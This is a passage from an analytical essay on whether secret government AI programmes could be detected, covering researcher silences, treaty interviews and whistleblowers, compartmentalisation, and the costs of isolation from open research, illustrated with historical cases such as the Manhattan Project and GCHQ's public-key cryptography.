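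These calculations assume that people fall silent independently, but often they don't. A start-up that hires 15 specialists from the same field would produce the same pattern as the secret programme. An analyst who sees a cluster can tell that the silences have a common cause, but needs other evidence to identify it.

### What silence proves in 2025 and 2026

Silence is becoming more common as AI companies grow more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategically important. Suppose the normal rate of silence in the worked example rose from 10% to 40%. The programme would then add only 30 silences, because 20 of its 50 recruits would have been silent anyway, and the standard deviation in the number of silences would be 22. Even an analyst who knew the normal rate exactly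 would probably miss the programme. Flyorov's method worked because physicists had published freely on fission until shortly before they fell silent. A researcher who had already stopped publishing when she joined OpenAI would show no such change if she moved to a secret programme.

An analyst today would have to look for other signs that researchers are still active, such as conference attendance, social media posts and the names that companies credit when they release a model. These also help to check on people who leave for quiet start-ups. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and the company said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Colleagues who leave together and then publish nothing may simply have joined a company like this, much as a missing physicist in 1941 had probably gone to work on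 radar. But a start-up normally has a name, investors and an office, so a group of good researchers with no identifiable employer would be more suspicious. A government could, however, set up a start-up as a cover.

Travel restrictions make absences from conferences harder to interpret. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel. A Chinese researcher who stops coming to American conferences may just be following this advice. If the restrictions last, foreigners will lose track of who the good researchers are, and won't know whose absence to look for. Foreigners lost track of Soviet physicists in this way after 1937, because Stalin's purges had made personal contact almost impossible. In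 1945 many Western officers and politicians thought the Soviets would need many years to build a bomb. Many scientists knew better, because they had met their Soviet colleagues before the purges.

Restrictions can also reveal a government's priorities if officials apply them selectively. A government that stops only one laboratory's staff from travelling shows foreign intelligence services which laboratory it cares about.

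The more likely a secret programme would be to cause a gap, the more the lack of one should reassure an observer. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a programme exists, and that a suspicious-looking gap appears in 20% of years without a programme. If a programme would cause such a gap 80% of the time, seeing none should lower her estimate to just under 3%. If it would do so only 30% of the time, her estimate should fall only to about 9%. The forum argument was probably quite strong when most leading researchers published freely, but it is much weaker now.

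### Tracking and interviewing researchers

Governments that agreed to ban some AI research could question researchers instead of waiting for them to go missing, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes in Article IX. They would identify fields close to the banned research, build relationships with the people working in them and interview them about their work. The paper says it may be feasible to track a significant fraction of the top researchers because there are so few of them, but that a project with only a few researchers might still escape notice.

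Inspectors would need some method of this kind, because after a ban a researcher's silence would be very weak evidence of a secret programme. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, so most people who stopped publishing would have stopped because they were obeying the law.

Intelligence agencies have tracked scientists before, with some success. After the Second World War the Soviet Union recruited German scientists for its nuclear programme, and British and American analysts tried to work out where they had gone. The analysts often knew each scientist's speciality, which suggested what his group might be doing. Attempts to recruit sources inside the programme mostly failed, but intercepted letters home were much more useful. Soviet censors made everyone use the same Moscow post-box number, so the analysts grouped the writers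 by the events they mentioned, such as an outbreak of scarlet fever or weekend visits. One group wrote a lot about the weather. By comparing its letters with weather charts and using a description of a train journey, British analysts placed the group within 20 miles of Kyshtym in 1951, two years after the first Soviet bomb test had surprised them. The reactor at Kyshtym had made the plutonium for that bomb.

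Openly agreed interviews would be less intrusive than reading people's letters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective. The treaty banning chemical weapons already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Unlike a whistleblower, an interviewee may reveal a violation by mistake. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that an interviewee might also reveal legitimate secrets, and suggest limiting the questions to a narrow range agreed in advance. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might sit in to prevent misconduct. That would protect her from the inspectors, but if her government were running the secret programme, she would be unlikely to reveal it with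 officials in the room.

Scher also lists research into better lie detection, while Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse it. Error is at least as serious a problem. Suppose inspectors interview 5,000 researchers, of whom 20 work for a secret programme, and use a test that catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. They would flag 16 guilty people and 498 innocent ones, so 97% of those flagged would have done nothing wrong. Scher thinks that even an unreliable signal could be worth following up. But a government could use these false positives as an excuse to harass its scientists, and Scher warns that inadequate safeguards could lead to political repression and excessive surveillance.

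Interviews are better at exposing a programme than at identifying its members. If each of the 20 had only a 5% chance of giving the programme away in an interview, independently of the others, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did. Coaching them, or not telling most of them what they were working on, would lower this.

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. Whistleblowing also intrudes much less on everyone else, since only people with something to report need to come forward. He points to the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

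### Programmes that leave no gap

A programme can avoid a visible gap by not recruiting famous researchers. Some capable researchers are not famous, and fame is a poor guide to ability. When Stalin needed a scientific head for the Soviet bomb project, he chose Igor Kurchatov over Abram Alikhanov, the better-known physicist, and Kurchatov's later work justified the choice. In Germany, according to Lowenhaupt, more renowned scientists looked down on a group that included Heinz Pose, but that group found an error in Werner Heisenberg's calculations and corrected the direction of the reactor work. The absence of new graduates is even harder to notice, because nobody has been keeping track of them. But a programme that avoids everyone with a reputation gives up most of the few hundred people who have led frontier work.

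A secret programme could leave well-known researchers in their public jobs, as the early American uranium work did. By November 1941 that work consisted of sixteen contracts, many with universities such as Columbia, Princeton and Chicago, so a physicist could do secret research without moving. Some scientists can even keep publishing. A Soviet chemist who defected in 1949 had worked under a professor named Petrov on porous metal membranes for separating uranium. Petrov had meanwhile published papers on "skeleton catalysts", which Lowenhaupt reports were made by the same method, so anyone counting his papers would have thought he was working as normal.

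For AI, the simplest way to avoid noticeable absences would be to put the secret programme inside a company that already employs the researchers. They would keep the same employer, office and public profile, and nobody would be surprised that they didn't discuss their work. A government could hide a great deal like this as long as it could trust the company and did not need the best people from several rivals. It would have to keep the secret from the researchers' colleagues, but an outsider checking whether any researchers had disappeared would find that none had.

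## How dividing staff into sealed cells protects a secret and slows the work

Organisers usually rely on compartmentalisation to keep a secret from colleagues, and sometimes from most of a programme's staff. They divide the staff into cells that have little contact with each other, and tell each person only what their task requires. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called this "the very heart of security" in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). He also believed that it sped up the work, because people who knew only about their own job would concentrate on it. Many of his scientists thought it slowed the work, and Leo Szilard complained about it for much of the war.

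### Who may know what

The organisers split the secret into parts that are not much use alone. For each part, they list the people who may know it and forbid them to discuss it with anyone else. Somebody has to fit the parts together, so a few leaders go on every list. The organisers also need a way to pass information between cells, because one cell will eventually need something that another knows.

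Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) show how this might work at an AI company in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, rather than the finished weights. They imagine a company with a training recipe that needs much less computing than its competitors' methods. Dr Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how far the recipe's efficiency depends on the data to decide what to prioritise next. If the company has no cells, she asks a colleague on Slack. He pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. A spy who gets into any of those employees' accounts now has a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

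The RAND researchers then tighten the rules through five levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker:

| Level | Attacker | How Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | She reads the full recipe in the company's files, which any employee can open |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Her manager asks the recipe team's leader, who sends only a summary |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal staff | A member of the recipe cell writes a sanitised summary, and software logs the transfer and flags unusual ones |
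| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Two members of the recipe cell must approve, and her copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Administrators who can't see the technical content pass on her question, and two people carry the answer over on a storage device |

At level 5 Chen and the recipe researchers work in separate shielded buildings, and she doesn't know who they are.

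Chen gets a useful summary at every level from 2 upwards, so the obvious loss is time. But she can only ask about problems she knows exist. Her new data might make the recipe fail in a large training run, but she doesn't see the recipe, and the people who could foresee the failure don't see her data.

When staff are divided into sealed cells, a disloyal employee can reveal much less than they otherwise could. Suppose a company has ten cells of 20 people, each holding a tenth of the secret, plus five leaders who see everything. To get the whole secret, a spy must recruit one member of every cell, or one leader. Without cells, any one of the 205 people could reveal all of it.

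The leaders are therefore the obvious targets, and so is anyone who runs the computers. Edward Snowden, who leaked a huge number of documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013, had been a systems administrator with access far beyond any one intelligence project. AI Frontiers reports that the agency afterwards required two authorised people to approve decisions involving sensitive data or high-risk tasks. AI tools can create the same weakness. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may show users material from cells they aren't in. At level 4, the RAND researchers would ban assistants that run on outside computers. A frontier company could run its own model instead, but it would need to limit what the model could read in each cell.

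Cells also do little to protect an idea that can be explained in a sentence. Experts at RAND's workshop said that some of the most important advances in AI are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A company can keep such an idea from people who don't need it, but everyone who uses it can remember it and repeat it elsewhere.

### A model of the trade-off

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) expressed this trade-off as a formula in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*. They were thinking of terrorist groups, but their model applies to any group whose members want to stay hidden but need to coordinate. They draw the group as a network, with a link between any two people who communicate directly.

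Their first measure, information, is high when messages travel through few links. In a group of *n* people, it equals *n*(*n* − 1) divided by the sum of the shortest distances between members, measured in links, with each pair counted once in each direction. It equals 1 if everyone talks directly to everyone else.

The second measure, secrecy, is the average share of the group that stays hidden after the authorities catch one member and identify everyone he talks to directly. If every member is equally likely to be caught and the network has *n* members and *m* links, secrecy is (*n*² − *n* − 2*m*)/*n*². Every extra link lowers it by the same amount. Lindelauf and colleagues then multiply information by secrecy, so a network that does very badly on either gets a low score.

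Take five people arranged as a star, with a leader who talks to the other four while they never talk to each other. Four pairs are one link apart and six pairs are two links apart. The distances add up to 16, or 32 in both directions, so information is 20/32, or 0.625. Catching the leader exposes everyone. Catching anyone else exposes two people and leaves three-fifths of the group hidden. The average is (0 + 4 × 0.6)/5, or 0.48, and the final score is 0.625 × 0.48 = 0.30. Here is the star beside three other arrangements of five people:

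| Network | Links | Information | Secrecy | Score | Score if well-connected members are likelier to be caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (everyone talks to everyone) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Line | 4 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Ring | 5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Star | 4 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The complete network scores zero only because the authorities find every link of the person they catch. If they find each link with probability *p*, its score rises to (*n* − 1)(1 − *p*)/*n*, while the star's is (*n* − 2*p*)/2*n*. The two scores are equal when *p* is one half, whatever the size of the group. So a group should let all its members talk to each other if they can usually do so undetected, and send everything through one person if it is under heavy surveillance.

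The last column of the table drops the assumption that everyone is equally likely to be caught. According to the notes to *R/secrecy.R*, software that calculates these measures, that assumption is reasonable at the start of an operation, but central people become easier to find later. The model then treats the authorities as moving at random from each person to one of his contacts, or staying where they are, so a member's chance of being caught is proportional to his number of contacts plus one. The star's leader now has a 5/13 chance of being the one caught, up from 1/5, and the ring scores better than the star.

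In larger groups, wheels, cells and rings with extra links score best in this version of the model. Suppose 100 people form ten cells of ten. Everyone talks freely within a cell, and the ten cell leaders talk to each other. If everyone is equally likely to be caught, the cells score 0.34 and a star scores 0.49. If well-connected people are more likely to be caught, the cells still score 0.34 but the star drops to 0.33. This advantage is tiny, and a slightly different formula could easily reverse it.

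The model leaves out some of the most important drawbacks and risks, including the load on the person at the centre. If the leader of a 100-person star spent ten minutes a day with each of the others, she would need 16.5 hours. A cell leader in the other arrangement talks to 18 people, which takes three hours. The model also leaves out the ideas people have when they talk. It treats two specialists who communicate through a leader as slightly slower than two who talk directly, but the leader may not know what is worth passing on, and specialists who never meet may never have the idea.

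The model measures secrecy as an average, which hides the worst case. The five-person star and line have the same secrecy, but one capture can expose everyone in the star and at most three people in the line. In reality, the authorities might also question the people they have identified and eventually identify the entire group.

Real groups don't follow the model very closely. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes a study of the cells behind attacks in Madrid and South East Asia, which became denser as they prepared to act. Its explanation is that groups change who talks to whom only when they feel threatened, because the change takes time and distracts from the attack. Al-Qaeda, for example, loosened its structure under pressure after 2001. The sociologist Nick Crossley also notes that covert networks vary in structure, although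 early researchers had expected the need for secrecy to shape them in particular ways. The formula is therefore useful for understanding the drawbacks of extra links, but not for deciding how to organise a laboratory.

### Groves against the colloquium

At Los Alamos, Groves had to accept much more openness than he wanted. The physicists insisted on discussing their work freely with each other, and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held a regular colloquium where scientific staff could hear about problems from across the laboratory. Groves disliked the colloquium but let it continue, though he tightly limited the laboratory's contact with the other sites. In the model's terms, Los Alamos was close to a complete network inside, with a few links to the rest of the project.

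Events in 1944 support Oppenheimer. Los Alamos had planned a plutonium bomb in which a gun would fire one piece of metal into another. The physicist Emilio Segrè's group there found that plutonium made in a reactor underwent too much spontaneous fission for this design, so the bomb would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. Within weeks Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives. Experts on explosives, metals, electronics and theory had to work together on the new design, which they tested successfully in July 1945. People who had known only their own part of the gun design could hardly have changed direction so fast.

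The evidence is not conclusive, because there was no similar laboratory with sealed cells to compare with Los Alamos. Groves could also have argued that the openness helped the atomic spies learn about much more than their own tasks.

Groves's barriers between sites and services slowed the work, as he later partly admitted. The US Navy was developing its own method of enriching uranium, by heating it in tall columns, and had little contact with the Army's bomb project. The Army's advisers had considered the method as a complete way of making bomb material and rejected it. In 1944 Oppenheimer learned more about the Navy's results and realised that its slightly enriched uranium could be fed into the other plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, to increase their output. Groves quickly had a plant built. At a government hearing in 1954 he said that failing to see this earlier was one of the things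 he most regretted. Poor communication was not the only reason for the delay, because the advisers had also failed to ask whether the method could be combined with others. But more people would have had a chance to ask that if the Navy's reports had circulated freely.

### Why Oak Ridge staff needed to know about neutrons

Compartmentalisation can make work dangerous as well as slow, as it did at Oak Ridge. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, Richard Feynman recalls that Segrè visited the plant and saw workers moving a large container of uranium solution, which they planned to handle the same way after enrichment. Senior officers knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, and believed the plant was safe because it would never have that much in one place. But nobody had told them that water slows neutrons down, or that slow neutrons can sustain a chain reaction in far less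 uranium. The radiation from such a reaction could have killed everyone nearby, even without a nuclear explosion.

Los Alamos sent Feynman to check the plant. He found that the staff could not make it safe unless they understood the physics, which Army security had kept from them. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the officers objected, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew how the material behaved. The senior officer thought it over and gave permission. Feynman explained how neutrons behave, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

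He told the story decades later and enjoyed telling stories, so the details may not be exact, but the problem is easy to believe. If the Army had only given the workers a rule, such as never to put two drums close together, a storeman who didn't know the reason might have stored drums on both sides of the same wall and thought he had obeyed it. No list of rules covers every case, but a person who knows the reason for a rule can deal with the cases it leaves out.

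This kind of error is hard to find from inside a single cell. The officers had the correct figure for a bomb, the workers followed their instructions, and the physicists at Los Alamos understood slow neutrons. No one noticed the danger until a person who understood the physics walked through the plant.

### The A-12 and the limits of outside review

The A-12 was a stealth attack aircraft that the US Navy ran as a special access programme. In 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a fixed-price contract worth $4.8 billion to develop it. The programme fell far behind schedule and ran well over budget, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled it in January 1991, before the aircraft had flown.

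In the Navy's own inquiry, finished in November 1990, the lawyer Chester Paul Beach put most of the blame on optimism rather than secrecy. He found that the contractors' cost reports had already shown the trouble, and that officials who had seen the figures chose to read them optimistically. He called the pressure to be optimistic an "abiding cultural problem" and did not think it was unique to the Navy. Open programmes also run late and over budget for this reason. Restricted access probably made the problem worse, because fewer outsiders could check on the programme and challenge the optimists.

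The contractors had a different complaint, that the government had learned a great deal about building stealth aircraft from earlier secret programmes and had failed to share it with them. If they were right, the two companies spent years and large sums on problems that engineers in another cell had already solved.

The courts never decided whether they were right that secrecy had caused the failure, so outsiders cannot tell. The government argued that a trial of the question would reveal military secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that if secrecy prevents a court from judging a defence like this one, neither side can use the court to get money from the other. The two sides settled in 2014.

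### Cells inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to use cells. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security, partly in response to DeepSeek's release of a rival model that January. Under a practice called "tenting", staff developing the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was inside the Strawberry tent before discussing the model in shared offices. One source said that at first people had access to everything or nothing. According to the newspaper, OpenAI also kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection and controlled access to some rooms with fingerprint checks.

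These measures are roughly at RAND's levels 2 and 3, with a few from level 4. They evidently did not stop the company from developing o1, one of the most important models of 2024, but nobody knows how much sooner the company would have finished the model without them.

Harris and Harris (2025) argue in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast is incompatible with the security that superintelligence would need. They interviewed more than 100 people, including staff at leading AI companies, and say that executives at some of these companies had shut down calls for better security. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the company didn't care about being spied on, because better security would make it fall behind in the race to AGI. He admitted this was a guess. Harris and Harris were also campaigning for much stricter security, and the people who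 agreed to talk to them may have been unusually worried. Still, a company would have little reason to resist security measures if they had no drawbacks.

RAND consulted 20 experts on AI and security. They generally did not dispute that strong protection was needed or that it was costly, but they disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the cost to a particular organisation. Most of the former intelligence staff considered physical measures such as soundproof rooms essential against foreign states, while some of the cybersecurity experts thought them unnecessary or too expensive.

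Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that levels 1 and 2 would hardly burden a company, that staff would notice the constraints at level 3, and that levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation works. At level 4, a company would limit foreign travel, review what its staff publish, and make people take holidays so that their stand-ins might notice anything suspicious. At level 5, it would ban remote work on protected methods and might require people to live on site. Nobody could belong to two of the most sensitive cells at once. They consider this rule particularly difficult for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

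Sella Nevo's reassurance that the strictest rules would affect only a small group was about protecting weights. The 2026 report, which he co-wrote, expects security and productivity to conflict more sharply when methods must be protected too. Methods exist in conversations, documents and people's heads, so protecting them means restricting much more of the working day. A secret programme that needs to hide how its model works, and not just stop thieves from copying it, should expect to lose more productivity.

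As a rough illustration of how delays might add up, suppose a research project takes 60 working days in an open laboratory, where staff can get answers from each other in a few minutes. The project needs ten answers from another cell, each depending on the one before. If each answer takes two days to pass through the approved channel, the project takes 80 days, and the laboratory works at three-quarters of its former speed.

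The RAND report says that better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given performance about threefold a year, or 27-fold over three years. A laboratory improving at three-quarters of that pace would manage a 12-fold cut, and would need 2.3 times as much computing as its rivals to get the same results. The two-day delay is invented, and researchers waiting for one answer can usually do something else, so the true loss might be much smaller. A laboratory can also copy methods that others publish. But the calculation leaves out the loss from questions nobody knew to ask, which may be larger.

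### Which work suffers least

Compartmentalisation does much less harm to modular tasks, which people can do without knowing much about the rest of the project, than to work that depends on such knowledge. Apple kept its hardware and software teams apart while developing the first iPhone. According to a 2008 article in Wired, the hardware engineers worked with fake software, while the software engineers used circuit boards hidden in wooden boxes. Only about 30 senior people had seen the finished phone when Steve Jobs announced it in January 2007. The division worked because the teams could agree on how the hardware and software had to fit together, and then each develop their own half.

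Groves's claim that ignorance improves efficiency was true of some jobs. At Oak Ridge, young women with no scientific training adjusted dials to keep a reading steady on the machines that separated uranium, without knowing what they were making. Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer who oversaw the plant, recalled in *The Road to Trinity* (1987) that they produced more than the physicists who had developed the machines, because the physicists kept stopping to investigate every small fluctuation.

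A group at Los Alamos worked faster after learning what its work was for. Its members were young soldiers who did calculations on punched-card machines, and when Richard Feynman took over the group, nobody had told them the purpose. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they worked at night without being asked, invented better methods, and solved nine problems in the next three months. That is nine times as fast, but the group also began to run several problems at once, so knowing the purpose doesn't explain all of the increase.

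Both jobs look routine, but the soldiers could still improve their method, while the women at Oak Ridge had one that already worked. So whether people can work well in ignorance depends mainly on whether the organisers want them to follow a procedure or improve it.

By that test, much of the work in a frontier AI programme could go into cells without great loss. Technicians can run a data centre without knowing what model its chips are training, and engineers can speed up a standard calculation without knowing which ideas the researchers are testing. Choosing the data, the model's structure and the training method is much harder to divide. A change to one can spoil another, so the people who make those choices need to talk freely.

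A programme could therefore keep a small open group at the centre and put everyone else in cells, roughly as Apple did. A central group of 30 would probably be too small for a frontier model, which has to combine results from many lines of research, but each person the organisers add could also reveal nearly everything.

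## What a programme loses when it is cut off from open research

A programme can let its researchers talk freely to each other and still forbid them to talk to anyone outside. Such a ban rules out some forms of outside contact but barely affects others. It is usually what people have in mind when they argue that secret science must fall behind because scientists build on each other's work.

### Reading, criticism, recruits and skills

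Of the benefits of open research, access to other people's work is the easiest for a secret programme to keep. Its researchers can still subscribe to journals and download papers. In AI, they can also download open-weight models, whose weights are free for anyone to copy.

Criticism is much harder to get, because if the staff can't send their work to a journal or present it at a conference, only insiders can find the mistakes. Suppose a method has a subtle flaw that one specialist in 200 would notice. A cell of 20 people has about a 10% chance of noticing it and a programme of 200 has a 63% chance, while 2,000 outside readers would almost certainly find it. These figures assume that each reader's chance of noticing the flaw is independent. Colleagues who have worked together for years tend to have the same blind spots, so a closed group would probably do worse.

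A secret programme can still hire people trained elsewhere, although some will refuse a job in which they can't publish. Recruits bring what they know about outside research when they join. Visitors, students and new staff regularly bring such knowledge to an open laboratory, but a secret programme tries to limit how many people come and go, so more of what its staff know about outside research is out of date.

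Staff also lose chances to pick up tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to write down and that people learn through practice and contact with skilled people. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser, and reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none had succeeded using written sources alone. The teams that succeeded had all been in personal contact with somebody who had a working laser. Code, unlike those lasers, can be copied exactly, but AI papers rarely list every approach that failed.

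Organisers give up these contacts because secrets leak through them. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit people's mistakes and indiscretions. A company can't easily prevent such leaks and still benefit from the contacts, because a researcher who describes her problem well enough to get useful advice has usually revealed what she is working on.

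### Scientists cut off by the First World War

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses the First World War to measure what scientists lose when foreign research stops reaching them. The war split the scientific world into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

The First World War severely disrupted scientific exchange between countries. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, according to librarians' stamps on each issue. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

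Iaria and colleagues looked at the references in 35,126 papers. After the First World War began in 1914, the share going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to the share going to research from the scientists' own country. References to enemy research from before the war did not fall in this way, so most scientists had probably not seen the new work, rather than seen it and refused to cite it.

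To find out whether this made scientists less productive, they followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had relied on the enemy's best research with fields that had relied on research from home. For example, 32% of American biochemists' references to leading research had been to work from the enemy camp, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published 0.15 fewer papers a year relative to the biologists, a fall of 33%. Scientists in fields that had relied on enemy research also became less likely to publish work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination. Their annual chance of doing so fell by about one in 1,000, to roughly zero.

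Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of enemy papers, judged by later citations, were hurt about twice as much by losing access as those who had relied on the top 3%. In absolute terms, output fell 5 to 15 times as much among scientists of above-median productivity as among the rest, partly because scientists who publish very little can't publish much less.

War disrupts research in many other ways, but the result held when Iaria and colleagues allowed for war deaths, left out chemists (many of whom were working on poison gas) and counted only papers in journals from a scientist's own camp. It's not certain how much of the loss came from the split between the camps and how much from a general breakdown of foreign contact. Scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own side seemed to lose about half as much as those who had relied on the enemy's, but for the top 1% of research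 the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14).

This evidence does not imply that a secret programme would lose 33% of its output, because the programme could still read the journals, which these scientists often could not. The scientists were also less isolated than a secret programme's researchers would be. An American biochemist in 1920 could publish, take students and argue with colleagues across the Allied countries. The study mostly measures what happens to researchers when others stop sharing their work. For a hidden AI programme, the closest equivalent would be if the leading companies stopped publishing.

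### Inventions that the patent office kept secret

In the Second World War the US government stopped outsiders from reading about selected inventions. From July 1940 the patent office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret. At first anyone who disobeyed risked only their patent rights, but a year later Congress added a penalty of up to two years in prison. Gross (2022) studied the more than 11,000 orders the patent office issued, covering radar, codes, synthetic rubber and much else, in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. At the end of November 1945 the government cancelled nearly all the orders still in force. An invention filed in 1940 might therefore have stayed secret for five years, and one filed in 1945 for a few months.

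Gross used this difference to estimate how secrecy affected later inventions. He identified 8,475 of the orders and compared the secret patents with others of the same type and year. Among firms and inventors outside the government's main wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. Most of the gap came from citing patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and the gap then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not cause people to forget the ideas permanently.

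Secrecy orders also drove some firms away from the affected technologies. In the late 1940s, relative to the early 1930s, a firm whose wartime patent applications in a technology had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in it than a firm with hardly any secret applications. The effect was largest for small firms.

But Gross found no clear effect of either kind on the contractors in the government's research programme. They had a customer for their secret inventions, and they could get permission to describe the inventions to military suppliers. He also found no effect on how often inventors cited their own earlier patents. People with access to the secret work apparently kept building on it, while most of the measurable harm fell on people without access.

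This is mildly encouraging for a secret programme. The private firms probably retreated because they couldn't sell inventions they weren't allowed to describe, a problem government laboratories don't have. But the contractors belonged to a large network that included many of the country's best scientists, and their isolation lasted five years at most. The estimates for the contractors are also too imprecise to rule out a modest loss. Gross left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, the most secret programme, because the government exempted them from the mass cancellation.

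The orders did protect the inventions. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in books and other patents until 1945, when the orders began to lapse.

Neither study measures what a group loses when it can read everyone else's work but nobody can read or criticise its own. The history of cryptography offers better evidence of this loss, because for decades government code-makers read the open literature and published almost nothing.

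### The British mathematicians who invented public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which someone had to deliver. This was a huge task for an army with thousands of radios. In 1969 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, thought of a way to avoid it. According to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, he got the idea from a secret 1940s paper from Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research arm. The paper described a receiver who adds noise to the telephone line and then subtracts it, so that an eavesdropper hears only noise. Ellis realised that the sender may not need a secret key if the receiver helps to scramble the message.

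In 1970 Ellis showed in an internal report that such a system was possible in principle, but he had no practical method. GCHQ got one in 1973 from a new recruit, Clifford Cocks, who had studied number theory at university. His method relied on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy, while working out the primes from their product is extremely hard. The receiver publishes the product, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps secret the primes needed to decode it. Cocks told Simon Singh, for *The Code Book* (1999), that the solution had taken him about half an hour. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found another method, by which two people can agree on a secret key over an open line.

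American academics then found all of this independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and Williamson's method in 1976. According to The Aperiodical, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced a version of Cocks's method, now called RSA, in 1977, four years after Cocks. GCHQ kept quiet until December 1997, when it began putting the British papers on the internet. Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

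Secrecy evidently did not stop a handful of people from having one of the most important ideas in computing before anyone doing open research did. They had read a secret paper from another country and hired someone with the right university training.

The British did much worse at developing public-key cryptography. Diffie and Hellman's version included digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message, and online banking and software updates now depend on them. The British never thought of signatures, according to Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, because people securing military communications don't run into the problems of business and personal ones. Outsiders who did have those problems could not read Ellis's secret report.

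The British also lacked critics who could tell them whether the methods were safe. In 1976 Williamson wrote in an internal report that he had come to doubt the whole theory, because he had no proof that it was secure. The Americans had no proof either, but they could invite anyone to attack their system. In 1977 Rivest, Shamir and Adleman offered $100 through *Scientific American* to anyone who could decode a message protected by a 129-digit number. Nobody succeeded until 1994, when a team of about 600 volunteers decoded it. Hellman and Ralph Merkle proposed a rival scheme based on a different mathematical puzzle, and Shamir broke it within a few years. By attacking each other's schemes in public, researchers learned which ones to trust and how long the numbers needed to be.

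O'Reilly says the secret environment worked against the British inventors. GCHQ also had other reasons for doing so little with the idea. Computers in the early 1970s were too slow to run the method cheaply, and even the open community took nearly 20 years to put it into everyday use, in web browsers. An agency with couriers to deliver its keys also needed the method less than two strangers doing business online.

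Ellis argues in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists gain by publishing first, but cryptographers get the most from their work by telling adversaries as little as possible. This is a good reason to hide a code that an agency uses, but a weaker one to hide an idea it isn't using, since secrecy then protects little and prevents others from improving the idea. The British kept non-secret encryption from their adversaries for six years, but they couldn't stop the Americans from publishing it after that.

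### Secret code-breakers who stayed 16 years ahead

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a much longer lead with a technique called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encodes many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the coded versions differ. In a badly designed cipher some differences turn up too often, and the attacker can use these to work out the key.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990. When they tried it on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the US government had approved for general use in 1977, they found the cipher surprisingly resistant. Their best attack needed about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages, too many for practical use. Small changes to the cipher's internal tables would have made it much easier to break.

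Don Coppersmith, who helped design the cipher at IBM, explained why in 1994. IBM's team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After talking to the NSA, which apparently already knew the technique, they agreed to say nothing, because revealing it would have reduced America's advantage over other countries. For years outsiders had suspected that the agency had deliberately weakened the tables.

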